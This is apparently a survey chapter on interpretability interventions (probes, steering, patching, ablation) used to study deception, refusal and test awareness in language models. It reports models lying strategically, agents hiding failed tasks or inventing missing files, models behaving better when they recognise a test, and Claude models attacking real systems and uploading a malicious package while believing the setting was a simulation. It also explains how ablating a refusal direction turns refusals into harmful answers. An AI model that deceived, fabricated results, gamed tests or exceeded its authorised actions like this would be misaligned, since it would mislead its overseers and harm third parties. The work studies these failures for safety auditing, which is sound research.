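A model can also answer a harmful request deceptively, with a reply that sounds harmful but is deliberately useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. Automated judges that score harmful answers mistook such replies for genuinely harmful ones.

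Readers may be unable to tell whether such an answer is wrong, so the researchers used EvilMath, a set of school arithmetic problems reworded around harmful topics, where answers can be checked. If a model solved the harmless version of a problem but got the harmful version wrong, they counted the answer as dishonest. For steering, they trained a probe on activations recorded while the model processed true facts, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be dishonest. They then added or subtracted the probe's direction at every token that QwQ-32B generated. Steering one way reduced dishonest answers to 5%, and steering the other way raised them to 96%.

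This result is partly about instructed lying, because a system prompt told the model to answer harmful questions dishonestly. The probe also learned from instructions, so its direction may represent the instruction, as the heads in the earlier patching experiments probably did. The fall to 5% is the more informative part of the result, because a strong push could make the model get sums wrong just by damaging it, but damage would not make it start getting them right.

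A second test offered deception as an option but did not require it. The prompt told the model to give up one of honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness when answering a harmful request, and gave an example of each option. Steering in one direction reduced the choice of dishonesty by 22%, and steering in the opposite direction increased it by 27%. These effects were smaller than in EvilMath, which fits the idea that much of the EvilMath result came from making the model follow or ignore its instructions.

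Panfilov and colleagues also trained a copy of QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems without any system prompt. The probe still separated the model's deceptive answers from its honest ones, but this test only read the model's activations and did not change them. The researchers also report that probes stopped working on models whose reasoning traces did not reflect what the models were doing.

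### Intervening before an agent's false report

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that were neither told to deceive nor explicitly rewarded for it. The agents, built on Qwen3-14B, were given tasks they could not properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent could report the problem or hide it, perhaps by inventing the missing file.

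For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed how it would end and used only activations from earlier steps. Their detector compared these activations with those from honest and deceptive training runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.894, and 0.904 when they left out the last seven of these earlier steps. The detector did no better than chance (0.512) with activations from each run's first step alone, but after ten steps the average score was 0.800.

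They then steered only the runs that the detector flagged, by adding a direction at every layer. This direction was the average difference between honest and deceptive runs, computed separately for each type of task and then averaged across types. The detector flagged 264 of 500 test runs, 216 of which had ended deceptively without steering. With steering, 121 of those 216 became honest, 88 stayed deceptive and 7 produced invalid output. Over all 500 runs, deceptive outcomes fell from 50.0% to 27.0%.

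Steering towards honesty also turned 13 of the 48 flagged honest runs deceptive. So some of the changes probably come from disturbing the agent at a sensitive point, which would turn some deceptive runs honest whatever the direction of steering. Deceptive runs changed about twice as often as honest ones, which suggests that the direction matters. But the paper reports no comparison with random directions, and Li and colleagues chose the steering strength that produced the most honest outcomes on the same test runs. They also say that their labels describe what the agent did and are not direct evidence that it intended to deceive.

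### Features labelled as deception

The directions in these experiments all came from contrasts between honest and dishonest activations. Another approach is to pick SAE features whose labels mention deception and reduce their activation. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried this in a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide their allegiance. The prompt makes the model the secret leader of one side, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose.

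All 38 models tested lied at least once. This result is weaker than it sounds because each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in just 2 of 10. The prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win" in a game where bluffing is normal.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features labelled as related to deception. Even with these features at their lowest setting, the model still claimed to be a "Snail" when its secret role was "Slugmaster". Adjusting a feature labelled as about bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool did work on topics. In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while the model lied. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

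DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels are inaccurate or that the lie depends on computations spread across many features. The banana result makes the first explanation plausible. Automatic labels describe the kind of text where a feature is active, but a model can lie without writing about lying. Under either explanation, only these labelled features failed, and a direction built from the model's own honest and dishonest runs might still have worked.

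Unlabelled features were more successful in a simulation of insider trading, where their activation patterns separated replies that made the trade from refusals. But the most informative features concerned topics such as securities regulation and quantity fields in structured data, so they may reflect the form of the reply. The test also compared making an illegal trade with refusing to, which is different from lying about the trade.

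The tests measured such different things that their percentages are not comparable.

| Test | Why the model might deceive | What the researchers changed | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment sentence, patched | Incentives in the scenario | Selected heads, over one sentence | Probability of that exact sentence | Fell by 31% to 77% |
| Commitment sentence, steered | Incentives in the scenario | Selected heads, for 50 tokens | Final actions that broke the scenario's rule | 63.0% to 51.9% |
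| Harmful maths | System prompt orders it | Residual stream, at every generated token | Wrong answers to solvable problems | As low as 5%, as high as 96% |
| Choice of value to give up | Prompt offers it as an option | Residual stream, at every generated token | The option the model picked | Down 22%, up 27% |
| Blocked agent | The task cannot be completed | Every layer, in flagged runs | Hidden failures and fabrications | 50.0% to 27.0% |
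| Secret role game | Lying helps to win | Features labelled as deception | False claims about its role | Lying continued |

### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov argues that deceptive-looking output does not establish that anything in the model favours deceiving. A program might toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone.

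Random sampling can have a similar effect in a language model. Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B yes-or-no questions about an equipment log and measured which answer each model gave the higher probability before sampling one. Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when the true one was more probable. The sampling settings allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. The same model can therefore look more or less deceptive under different settings.

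The prompt can also supply the role and objective that seem to explain the deception. In a simulation from earlier research on strategic deception, the model plays Alpha, a trading system that has acted on a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager then asks whether it had the information in advance. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profit, but also by 3 points when concealment forfeited it. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model pursuing profit should have concealed less in the second case. The comparison is exploratory because the models did not reliably pass checks of whether they understood the payoffs.

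One prompt gave only the circumstances and a goal that concealment would serve. Adding an instruction for Alpha to credit public analysis and leave out the source raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

One of Shkolnikov's experiments does support a deceptive mechanism. With no money at stake, the models preferred concealment more when Amy did not already know about the tip, by 33 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, so the chance to mislead her affected their preference. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

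The intervention studies can answer some of these objections. Merrill and Srivastava estimated the chance of deception from 50 continuations, so a single chance word choice cannot create a juncture. Their honest and deceptive branches also share the same prompt, so the role and objective cannot explain the difference between them. Li and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always picks its top-ranked token, and their tasks neither assign a dishonest character nor reward deception. Their steering result is the best evidence against the objection that prompts supply the motive, provided that random directions do not have a similar effect.

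In the commitment results, either outcome is still possible before a juncture, and random sampling of words helps determine which one occurs. Shkolnikov found something similar after asking models to choose one of ten options secretly. The models had no settled choice until one appeared in the text, and their later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. The sentence at a juncture may likewise create the commitment rather than reveal an intention hidden earlier in the trace. This is compatible with Merrill and Srivastava's definition of commitment.

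Some of their prompts also name the deceptive tactic. The car seller has to choose between disclosing and concealing a defect, and the job candidate's list of actions includes claiming a higher offer. These scenarios show how a model selects a deceptive option, but they are poor evidence that it devised one.

None of the intervention studies varied what the deceived person already knew, so their results don't show whether the model acted as it did because it would mislead someone. An agent that invents a missing file might only be reproducing what a finished task usually looks like. Patching between two runs that differ only in whether Amy knows about the tip would combine intervention with a change in what the deceived person knows.

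Shkolnikov also concludes that no existing experiment has shown that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself. Probably none could, because whatever a model does comes from its training, its prompt and sampling, and a sceptic can always trace an objective to one of them. But as Shkolnikov accepts, deception can do harm wherever the objective came from, so an intervention that prevents it is valuable either way.

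## Why a successful intervention may not reveal the model's own mechanism

Steering along a direction can reduce deception even if the model never relied on that direction to deceive, because strong steering may affect later layers in ways that ordinary text does not. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate control over a behaviour from two stronger claims. The first, sufficiency, is that the values a feature takes on ordinary inputs are enough to produce the behaviour. The second, use, is that the model's own computation depends on those values.

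Che and Li's main example is an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. The feature tends to be more active when a question names a film, song, city or basketball player that the model has little information about. Steering with it produces replies such as "I don't know". Che and Li repeated the published steering, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream at every token from the name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unfamiliar names, such replies rose from 33% to 79%.

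The published steering raises the feature to about 118, far outside its natural range. On a second set of 400 questions, the feature's value at the last token of the name was typically about 5 and never exceeded 32. Che and Li then set the feature at that one token to 15.5, near the top of what ordinary questions produce. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the feature to 118 at the same token raised the share by 12 points. The 1.5-point rise should be compared with this 12-point rise, not with the effect of the published steering, which also changed many more tokens.

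A second published feature, which is more active for familiar names, did no better. On 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used a common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") than when it used a rare name for the same thing ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole residual stream at one position from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points. The information that helps the model is present at that position, but this feature does not carry it.

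### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure sufficiency and use, Che and Li work with matched pairs of prompts. The behaviour is more common on the target prompt (here, a question about an unfamiliar name) than on the comparison prompt (a question about a familiar one). Installation copies the feature's value from the target prompt into the comparison prompt, and removal copies it the other way. If B is the rate of the behaviour, the scores are

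installation = [B(comparison, with the target's value) − B(comparison)] / [B(target) − B(comparison)]

removal = [B(target) − B(target, with the comparison's value)] / [B(target) − B(comparison)]

Downstream rescue needs two changes in one run. The researcher edits an early layer so that the behaviour becomes less common on target prompts, then restores the feature's original value in a later layer while the early edit stays in place:

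rescue = [B(target, edited and restored) − B(target, edited)] / [B(target) − B(target, edited)]

Installing a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, which does not show that the model normally uses it. Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue effects, because either test alone can miss a feature that the model uses.

The tested direction was the difference in mean activations between unfamiliar and familiar names in Llama 3.1 8B. On 400 pairs, the model answered "I don't know" to 299 target prompts and 120 comparison prompts, a difference of 179. Installing the direction raised the comparison count from 120 to 280, or 160/179 = 0.89 of the difference. Removing it lowered the target count only from 299 to 287, or 12/179 = 0.07. The early edit lowered the target count from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it to 262, a rescue of 13/50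 = 0.26.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unfamiliar-name direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unfamiliar-name direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Pythia-70M, 147 grammar features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The directions in Llama and Gemma are defined the same way, but the two models show opposite patterns when the direction is installed or removed. In Llama, installing the direction at its natural value is almost enough to produce the behaviour, yet the model barely depends on it at this token. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates most of the difference between the prompts, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter of that difference. Someone who ran only one of the tests would conclude that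 the same kind of direction is important in one model and unimportant in the other.

All four confidence intervals for the two single features include zero, but they are wide. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that feature could still account for about a third of the difference.

The grammar features, which help a very small model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses", show that high scores are possible. The comparison favors them, though, because Che and Li changed these features at all six layers and the others at only one. The scores also depend on how a researcher writes a value into the model. An SAE has an encoder, which reads features from the residual stream, and a decoder, which converts them back into a vector. The scores in the table come from adding decoder vectors. When Che and Li instead looked for a change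 that made the encoder read almost exactly the target values, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so matching the feature values more closely can reproduce the natural state less accurately.

### Refusal at one site and everywhere

The original refusal experiments ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, so they did not show where the model relies on it. To check their method, Che and Li fitted a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B and intervened only at the last token of the prompt at layer 15. Their prompts differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse, so the results below concern instructed refusal and may not hold for harmful requests.

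| Intervention | Where | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the projection to the average for refused prompts | One layer and token | +29 points |
| Set the projection to the average for answered prompts | One layer and token | −6 points |
| Set the projection to zero | One layer and token | −5 points |
| Directional ablation | Every layer and token | −45 points |

The 29-point rise is reassuring about the tests because it shows that a natural value along the right direction can have a large effect at just one token. Removing the direction at the same site had a much smaller effect. Setting it to zero there gave nearly the same result as setting it to its natural average, so the 45-point fall must come from ablating the direction in more places. The model could represent the decision to refuse at several sites, or later layers could add the direction back after a deletion at one of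 them. In either case, changing a direction at one site can be enough to change the model's behavior even if the model hardly needs the direction there.

### When either component is enough, and when both are required

Two components are enough to produce both profiles in the first table. Suppose components A and B are both on during a harmful request and off during a harmless one. One model refuses if at least one of them is on, while another refuses only if both are.

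| Experiment | A | B | Refuses if either is enough | Refuses if both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, untouched | on | on | yes | yes |
| Harmful request, A ablated | off | on | yes | no |
| Harmful request, both ablated | off | off | no | no |
| Harmful request, both ablated, A restored | on | off | yes | no |
| Harmless request, untouched | off | off | no | no |
| Harmless request, A installed | on | off | yes | no |

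If either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a behavior, removing A has an effect of 0 and installing A has an effect of 1. If both components are required, these scores are reversed, although A contributes the same amount in both models. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the "either" pattern can appear in real networks as parallel backup heads, and the "both" pattern as one head that depends on another.

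Real scores are usually fractions, but a rough calculation still says something about them. Assume that each pair of prompts follows one of four rules: either component is enough, both are required, only A matters, or only B matters. Installing A works under the first and third rules, and removing A works under the second and third. The third rule cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

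installation − removal = share where either is enough − share where both are required

For the Llama direction, the difference is 0.89 − 0.07 = 0.82, so on these assumptions something else could replace the direction in at least 82% of cases. For Gemma it is 0.27 − 0.61 = −0.34, so the direction needed something else to work with it in at least 34% of cases. The low rescue score in Llama fits less well. If the direction is usually enough by itself, restoring it should have undone most of the early edit's effect, but it undid about a quarter. The early edit may have disturbed something else that the model needs. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 50 answers to recover.

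### Self-repair, real and apparent

Self-repair occurs when a second component takes over only after the first is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, leaving about 30% visible. With several backups, or a small original effect, the remainder could be too small to distinguish from noise. Silencing Pandey's shared heads at 70 billion parameters did not change agreement, so the heads could be either redundant or irrelevant.

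Ablating several layers together can help to show whether later layers repair the effect of ablating one. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did this in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts spoken requests. They measured refusal as the gap between the logits of words that begin a refusal and those that begin an answer. Ablating the refusal direction at layer 8 lowered this gap by only 0.10, while ablating it at layers 8 to 15 together lowered it by 6.01. Repair by the later layers would explain the difference. A simpler possibility is that layer 15 produced most of the joint effect, since it is in the range where ablating a single layer already has a large effect. Leaving out layer 15 would have made the test cleaner.

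Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair after an ablation comes from effects that were already present before it. They describe components called counterweights, which always push against an earlier component in proportion to its signal. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer and a later counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 2. Deleting the neuron's signal also reduces the counterweight's output to zero, so the total falls to 0. The total has dropped by 2 instead of 4, as if the later component had repaired half of the damage. A true backup could produce the same drop by contributing nothing at first and adding 2 after the deletion, so that the total falls from 4 to 2.

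Removing only part of the signal separates the two accounts. At half strength, the counterweight subtracts 1. A backup that switches on only when the signal has gone still contributes nothing. Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total preference for the right answer. The researchers varied these neurons' signal λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed), and measured what each later component contributed:

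contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and a negative slope γ marks a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted with the signal at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A component that contributed only once the signal vanished would not produce such a line.

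The result covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general. If a neuron has a counterweight, the fall in performance after ablation correctly measures the neuron's net effect on the intact model, but not its direct contribution. If it has a true backup, the fall understates how much the intact model relies on it. Ahmad and colleagues did not run the test on refusal or sycophancy, where it could show whether the weak effects of single-site ablations come from backups.

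### Patches that open an unused route

Patching a direction, as opposed to a whole component, can create an effect that neither of the original runs contained. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how. To patch a unit vector v from run A into run B, the researcher changes only the amount of v:

x' = x(B) + (v·x(A) − v·x(B))v

Suppose an activation has two numbers, later layers read only the second, and the activations in runs A and B are x(A) = (5, 1) and x(B) = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation from A to B doesn't change the output, because the runs differ only in the first number. Patching only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2, which weights both numbers equally, gives a different result. The projections of x(A) and x(B) onto v are 6/√2 and 2/√2, so the patched activation is (1, 1) + (2, 2) = (3, 3). The output changes because the second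 number is now 3, although it was 1 in both runs.

The prompts differ along a direction that later layers ignore. The patch uses this difference to change the activation along a dormant direction, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary between the prompts. This makes the patched direction, v, look as if it carried the information that distinguishes A from B. MLP layers are especially prone to this because their hidden activations contain many directions that the layer's final step discards. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer seemed to change what the model represented about the names' positions, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

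Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that both directions represent the information and normally cancel each other's effects, although the arithmetic allows it. Their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information, and they think it would be odd for each of those layers to contain a hidden pair of cancelling representations.

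Researchers can do a simple check by comparing the direction's effect with that of copying the whole component. In the example, copying the whole component does nothing, which is a reason to doubt the direction. The risk is greatest when researchers find a direction by gradient descent, because the search optimizes for the desired effect however it is produced. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less vulnerable. They found a direction there for the same name-position information, and it held up in further tests. Most of the refusal and deception experiments used the residual stream or attention heads, as did Che and Li's tests. The illusion is therefore more a reason for care with directions inside MLP layers than an objection to those results.

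### Zeros and other unnatural states

An intervention can also fail by putting the model into a state it cannot handle. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) ablated the refusal direction in a recurrent model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The model then produced nonsense. When they set the projection onto that direction to its average on harmless prompts, rather than to zero, the text was coherent. After inspecting the activations, they judged that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

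Zero can even be an extreme value. Ahmad and colleagues convert any replacement value v into a position on their scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For a given statement, m is halfway between the neuron's value on it and its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and Δ is the second value minus the first. If the neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the false version, then for the true statement m is 4 and Δ is −4. Zeroing the neuron during the true statement gives λ = −2, which is twice as far from m as a full reversal. During the false statement Δ is 4, so zeroing gives λ = +2, which strengthens the normal signal. Zeroing would push the model towards "false" in both cases, while the researcher believed it had removed the neuron's signal. This could explain some of the changes Pandey saw after zeroing heads in Gemma and Qwen, and substituting average outputs would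 test for it.

Researchers who delete components can partly address this problem. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares deletions of the same size in the same model, so damage that any deletion would cause affects both sides of the comparison. It also checks that the model still performs well on unrelated tasks, a check that a broken model should fail. Using natural values reduces the problem further but does not eliminate it. When Che and Li copy a feature's value from one prompt into another, the value is natural, but its combination with the rest of the activation may be one that no text produces.

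### Gradient shortcuts

Attribution patching, the gradient estimate that Merrill and Srivastava used to rank heads, assumes that the output score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way along the patch. Writing δ for the change in the activation, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the true effect as

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

The Hessian matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Suppose two scalar activations, a and b, both rise from 0 to 2, and the score depends on the first as 0.1a + 0.5a² and on the second as 0.5b. The gradients at 0 are 0.1 and 0.5, so attribution patching estimates effects of 0.2 and 1. The true effects are 2.2 and 1, so the estimates rank the two activations in the wrong order. Adding the second-order term, ½ × 2² × 1 = 2, to the first estimate gives the true effect of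 2.2.

Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, not from the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Earlier corrections based on the component alone could not have fixed this. Zhang and Wang flag unreliable estimates by the size of the second term relative to the first, and compute the correction only for those. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

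The harm from estimation errors depends on what happens after the ranking. Merrill and Srivastava patched the heads they had selected, so an inflated estimate could not create a false effect in their final results. It could still lead them to select a head that matters little, and an underestimate could exclude one that matters. Their selections of 8 or 128 heads worked, but the smallest sufficient set may be different.

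### What the contrast contains, and which controls can tell

A refusal direction can capture differences in topic and phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts, as well as the difference in harm. Matching the topics does not reliably solve this. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that contrasting prompts on the same topics can yield directions with almost no effect on refusal.

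Foo and Lee show how much the choice of harmless prompts can matter. They matched each harmful spoken request with a harmless one from the same field, such as a question about containing malware, but the harmless prompts came from templates while the harmful ones were worded naturally. Ablating the resulting direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the refusal gap by 7.10. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, ablating it lowered the gap by only 1.79. Phrasing may explain much of the smaller effect, but the new prompts came from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound alarming. If the model was already inclined to refuse some of them, the contrast would have lost part of its refusal signal too.

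The usual control, a random direction, could not have revealed this. Random directions changed the gap by no more than 0.02 at any site in the main experiment and had no effect in the recomputed version. A random direction is a very weak control for ablation. In a space with d dimensions, its typical cosine similarity with an activation is about 1/√d, or 1/64 if d is 4,096. Ablating it then removes a component less than 2% as long as the activation, so ablating almost any direction that the model uses will have a larger effect. Random directions are a fairer control for steering, because the researcher can add vectors of the same length in both cases.

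Norm-matched controls address the possibility that the model reacts to the size of a change or of the activation. After ablating a direction, Foo and Lee rescaled each activation to its original length, so their effects cannot come from shorter activations. For example, an activation of (3, 4) that loses its first number becomes (0, 4), which they would rescale to (0, 5). Layer-matched controls change randomly chosen components, with the same number in each layer as in the original intervention. Eswar and colleagues used them to check that refusal depended on which components they silenced and not only on the depth of those components.

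Structure-matched controls are the most demanding. Foo and Lee computed directions between two sets of harmless prompts. These directions reflect differences the model represents, but not differences in harm. Across eight such splits, ablating the direction changed the gap by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The main effect of 7.10 is far above that range, but the recomputed direction's effect of 1.79 is within it. The evidence that the recomputed direction concerns harm is therefore much weaker than a comparison with random directions would suggest. Foo and Lee describe their direction as linked to refusal, not as a measure of harmfulness.

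They also report a rescue experiment in which restoring the ablated amount brought back 95% of the effect, while a random direction brought back none. This is weaker evidence than the word "rescue" implies, because they restored the amount at the same layer where they had just removed it, so the activation at the last token was almost identical to the original. Che and Li instead damage an earlier layer, so their rescue succeeds only if the feature carries the effect forward.

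Even when an intervention passes every control on an internal score, researchers still need to check how it affects behaviour. Ablation changed the refusal gap by broadly similar amounts in four audio models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA.

### The claim each design can support

Joshi and colleagues describe the common problem as one of identification. Several explanations may predict the same experimental results, in which case repeating the experiment cannot show which is correct. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, ablating one component cannot distinguish an unimportant component from one with a backup, but ablating the component and its possible backup together, then restoring the component,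 can.

More data from the same experiment answers a narrower question, how precisely the researchers know the average effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching score as an estimate that belongs to a stated set of prompts and a stated way of choosing interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error ε at 95% confidence:

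n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.1 requires 185 tests, and a margin of 0.05 requires 738. These counts assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a wider interval, which Asiaee also derives.

Intervening on different components can produce the same effect, even when the effect is precise and well controlled. Eswar and colleagues used two methods to select components to silence so that a model would refuse more. The methods chose largely different sets, but silencing either set increased refusal of requests about hate and crime, while silencing random components from the same layers did not. Since either set is sufficient, there is no more reason to call one the refusal mechanism than the other.

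| Design | Claim it can support | Rival explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The property is readable at this site | The model does not use it |
| Steering beyond the natural range | A strong push here changes the behaviour | Ordinary values do little, or the push opens an unused route |
| Installing a natural value | Ordinary values here reproduce a measured share of the behaviour | The model usually relies on something else |
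| Removing a value at one site | A measured share of the behaviour depends on this value | If there is no effect, a backup has taken over |
| Downstream rescue | Part of an earlier edit's effect passes through this feature | Other features carry the rest |
| Ablating a direction everywhere | The behaviour weakens when the direction is absent | The direction also carries topic or wording, and its location is unknown |

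Before concluding that a direction represents honesty or refusal inside the model, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that intervening on it works on new kinds of prompt, leaves other behaviour unchanged, and combines with other interventions as the proposed mechanism predicts. Calling it the only mechanism would also require searching for others and finding none.

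## What these experiments can tell a safety auditor

An auditor has to judge how a model will behave once people rely on it, usually before anyone has ruled out every rival explanation. Interventions can help answer three of an auditor's questions.

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model hide what it knows? | A change within the natural range brings out correct answers that the model had withheld, and control changes do not | The same procedure exposes a model trained to hide answers, but finds nothing here | The model may not know the answers, or may hide them by another route |
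| Does it behave better because it detects a test? | Misbehaviour rises when the internal sign of a test falls to its level in ordinary use | Misbehaviour stays level although the model stops treating the task as a test | Something else may still reveal the test |
| Has training only masked a behaviour? | Restoring an internal value from before training revives the behaviour, and the same value does not create it in a model that never had it | Restoring the value does nothing, and varied prompts and further training also fail to revive the behaviour | The behaviour may depend on a part that nobody restored |

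A null result, meaning no measurable change, is weak evidence that a model is safe unless the same procedure has worked on a model that has the problem. Without that comparison, an auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or the direction was badly chosen.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

Developers have used interventions most visibly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations and repeated the measurement, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, counts this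 work among the case studies that changed his view of the field.

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes the company's system card, a document of test results published with the model, which reports that inhibiting the representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour and had little effect on others. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing the representation raised deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any previous generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026.

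These results are good evidence that a clean score on a safety test can depend on the model recognising the test, but they are poor estimates of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Subtracting a large vector can push activations below any value they take in ordinary use, which may cause some of the extra misbehaviour. The vector may also represent more than test recognition. Safety tests tend to involve temptations, suspicious emails and invented companies, so a contrast between tests and ordinary tasks could pick up suspicion or moral danger. Suppressing the vector might then make the model worse at detecting harm, which would increase misbehaviour even if test recognition played no part.

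A control vector can separate some of these effects. Suppose that suppressing evaluation awareness raises misaligned behaviour from 1% to 10%, and that steering by the same amount along a control vector, the difference between two kinds of ordinary task, raises it to 6%. Only 4 of the 9 percentage points can then be attributed to suppressing evaluation awareness. The auditor could also ask the steered model whether the action is harmful. If it no longer identifies the action as harmful, the steering has changed too much to isolate the effect of evaluation awareness.

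If suppression produces no misbehaviour, the strength of the conclusion depends on the number of runs. A model that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 runs without misbehaviour cannot exclude a rate just under 3%.

Auditors cannot solve the problem of evaluation awareness just by discarding the runs in which a model says it is being tested. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog took its main case studies from runs without such remarks, but its authors considered this far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to show even more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6, so the problem has grown with newer models.

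### When a supposed test excuses harm

Models that believe they are being tested do not always behave better. Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment covers incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

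Anthropic investigated by resampling, which means editing the evidence the model sees and restarting it from a chosen point in the transcript. Stronger evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

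Resampling intervenes on the text, so the model computes every activation from actual text, and none takes a value that text could not produce. This avoids one weakness of steering, but an edited sentence can change many beliefs at once. In this investigation, resampling also gave a clearer result than the interpretability analyses, which only "weakly suggested" that what Mythos 5 wrote might be inconsistent with its internal state or overstate its confidence.

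In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

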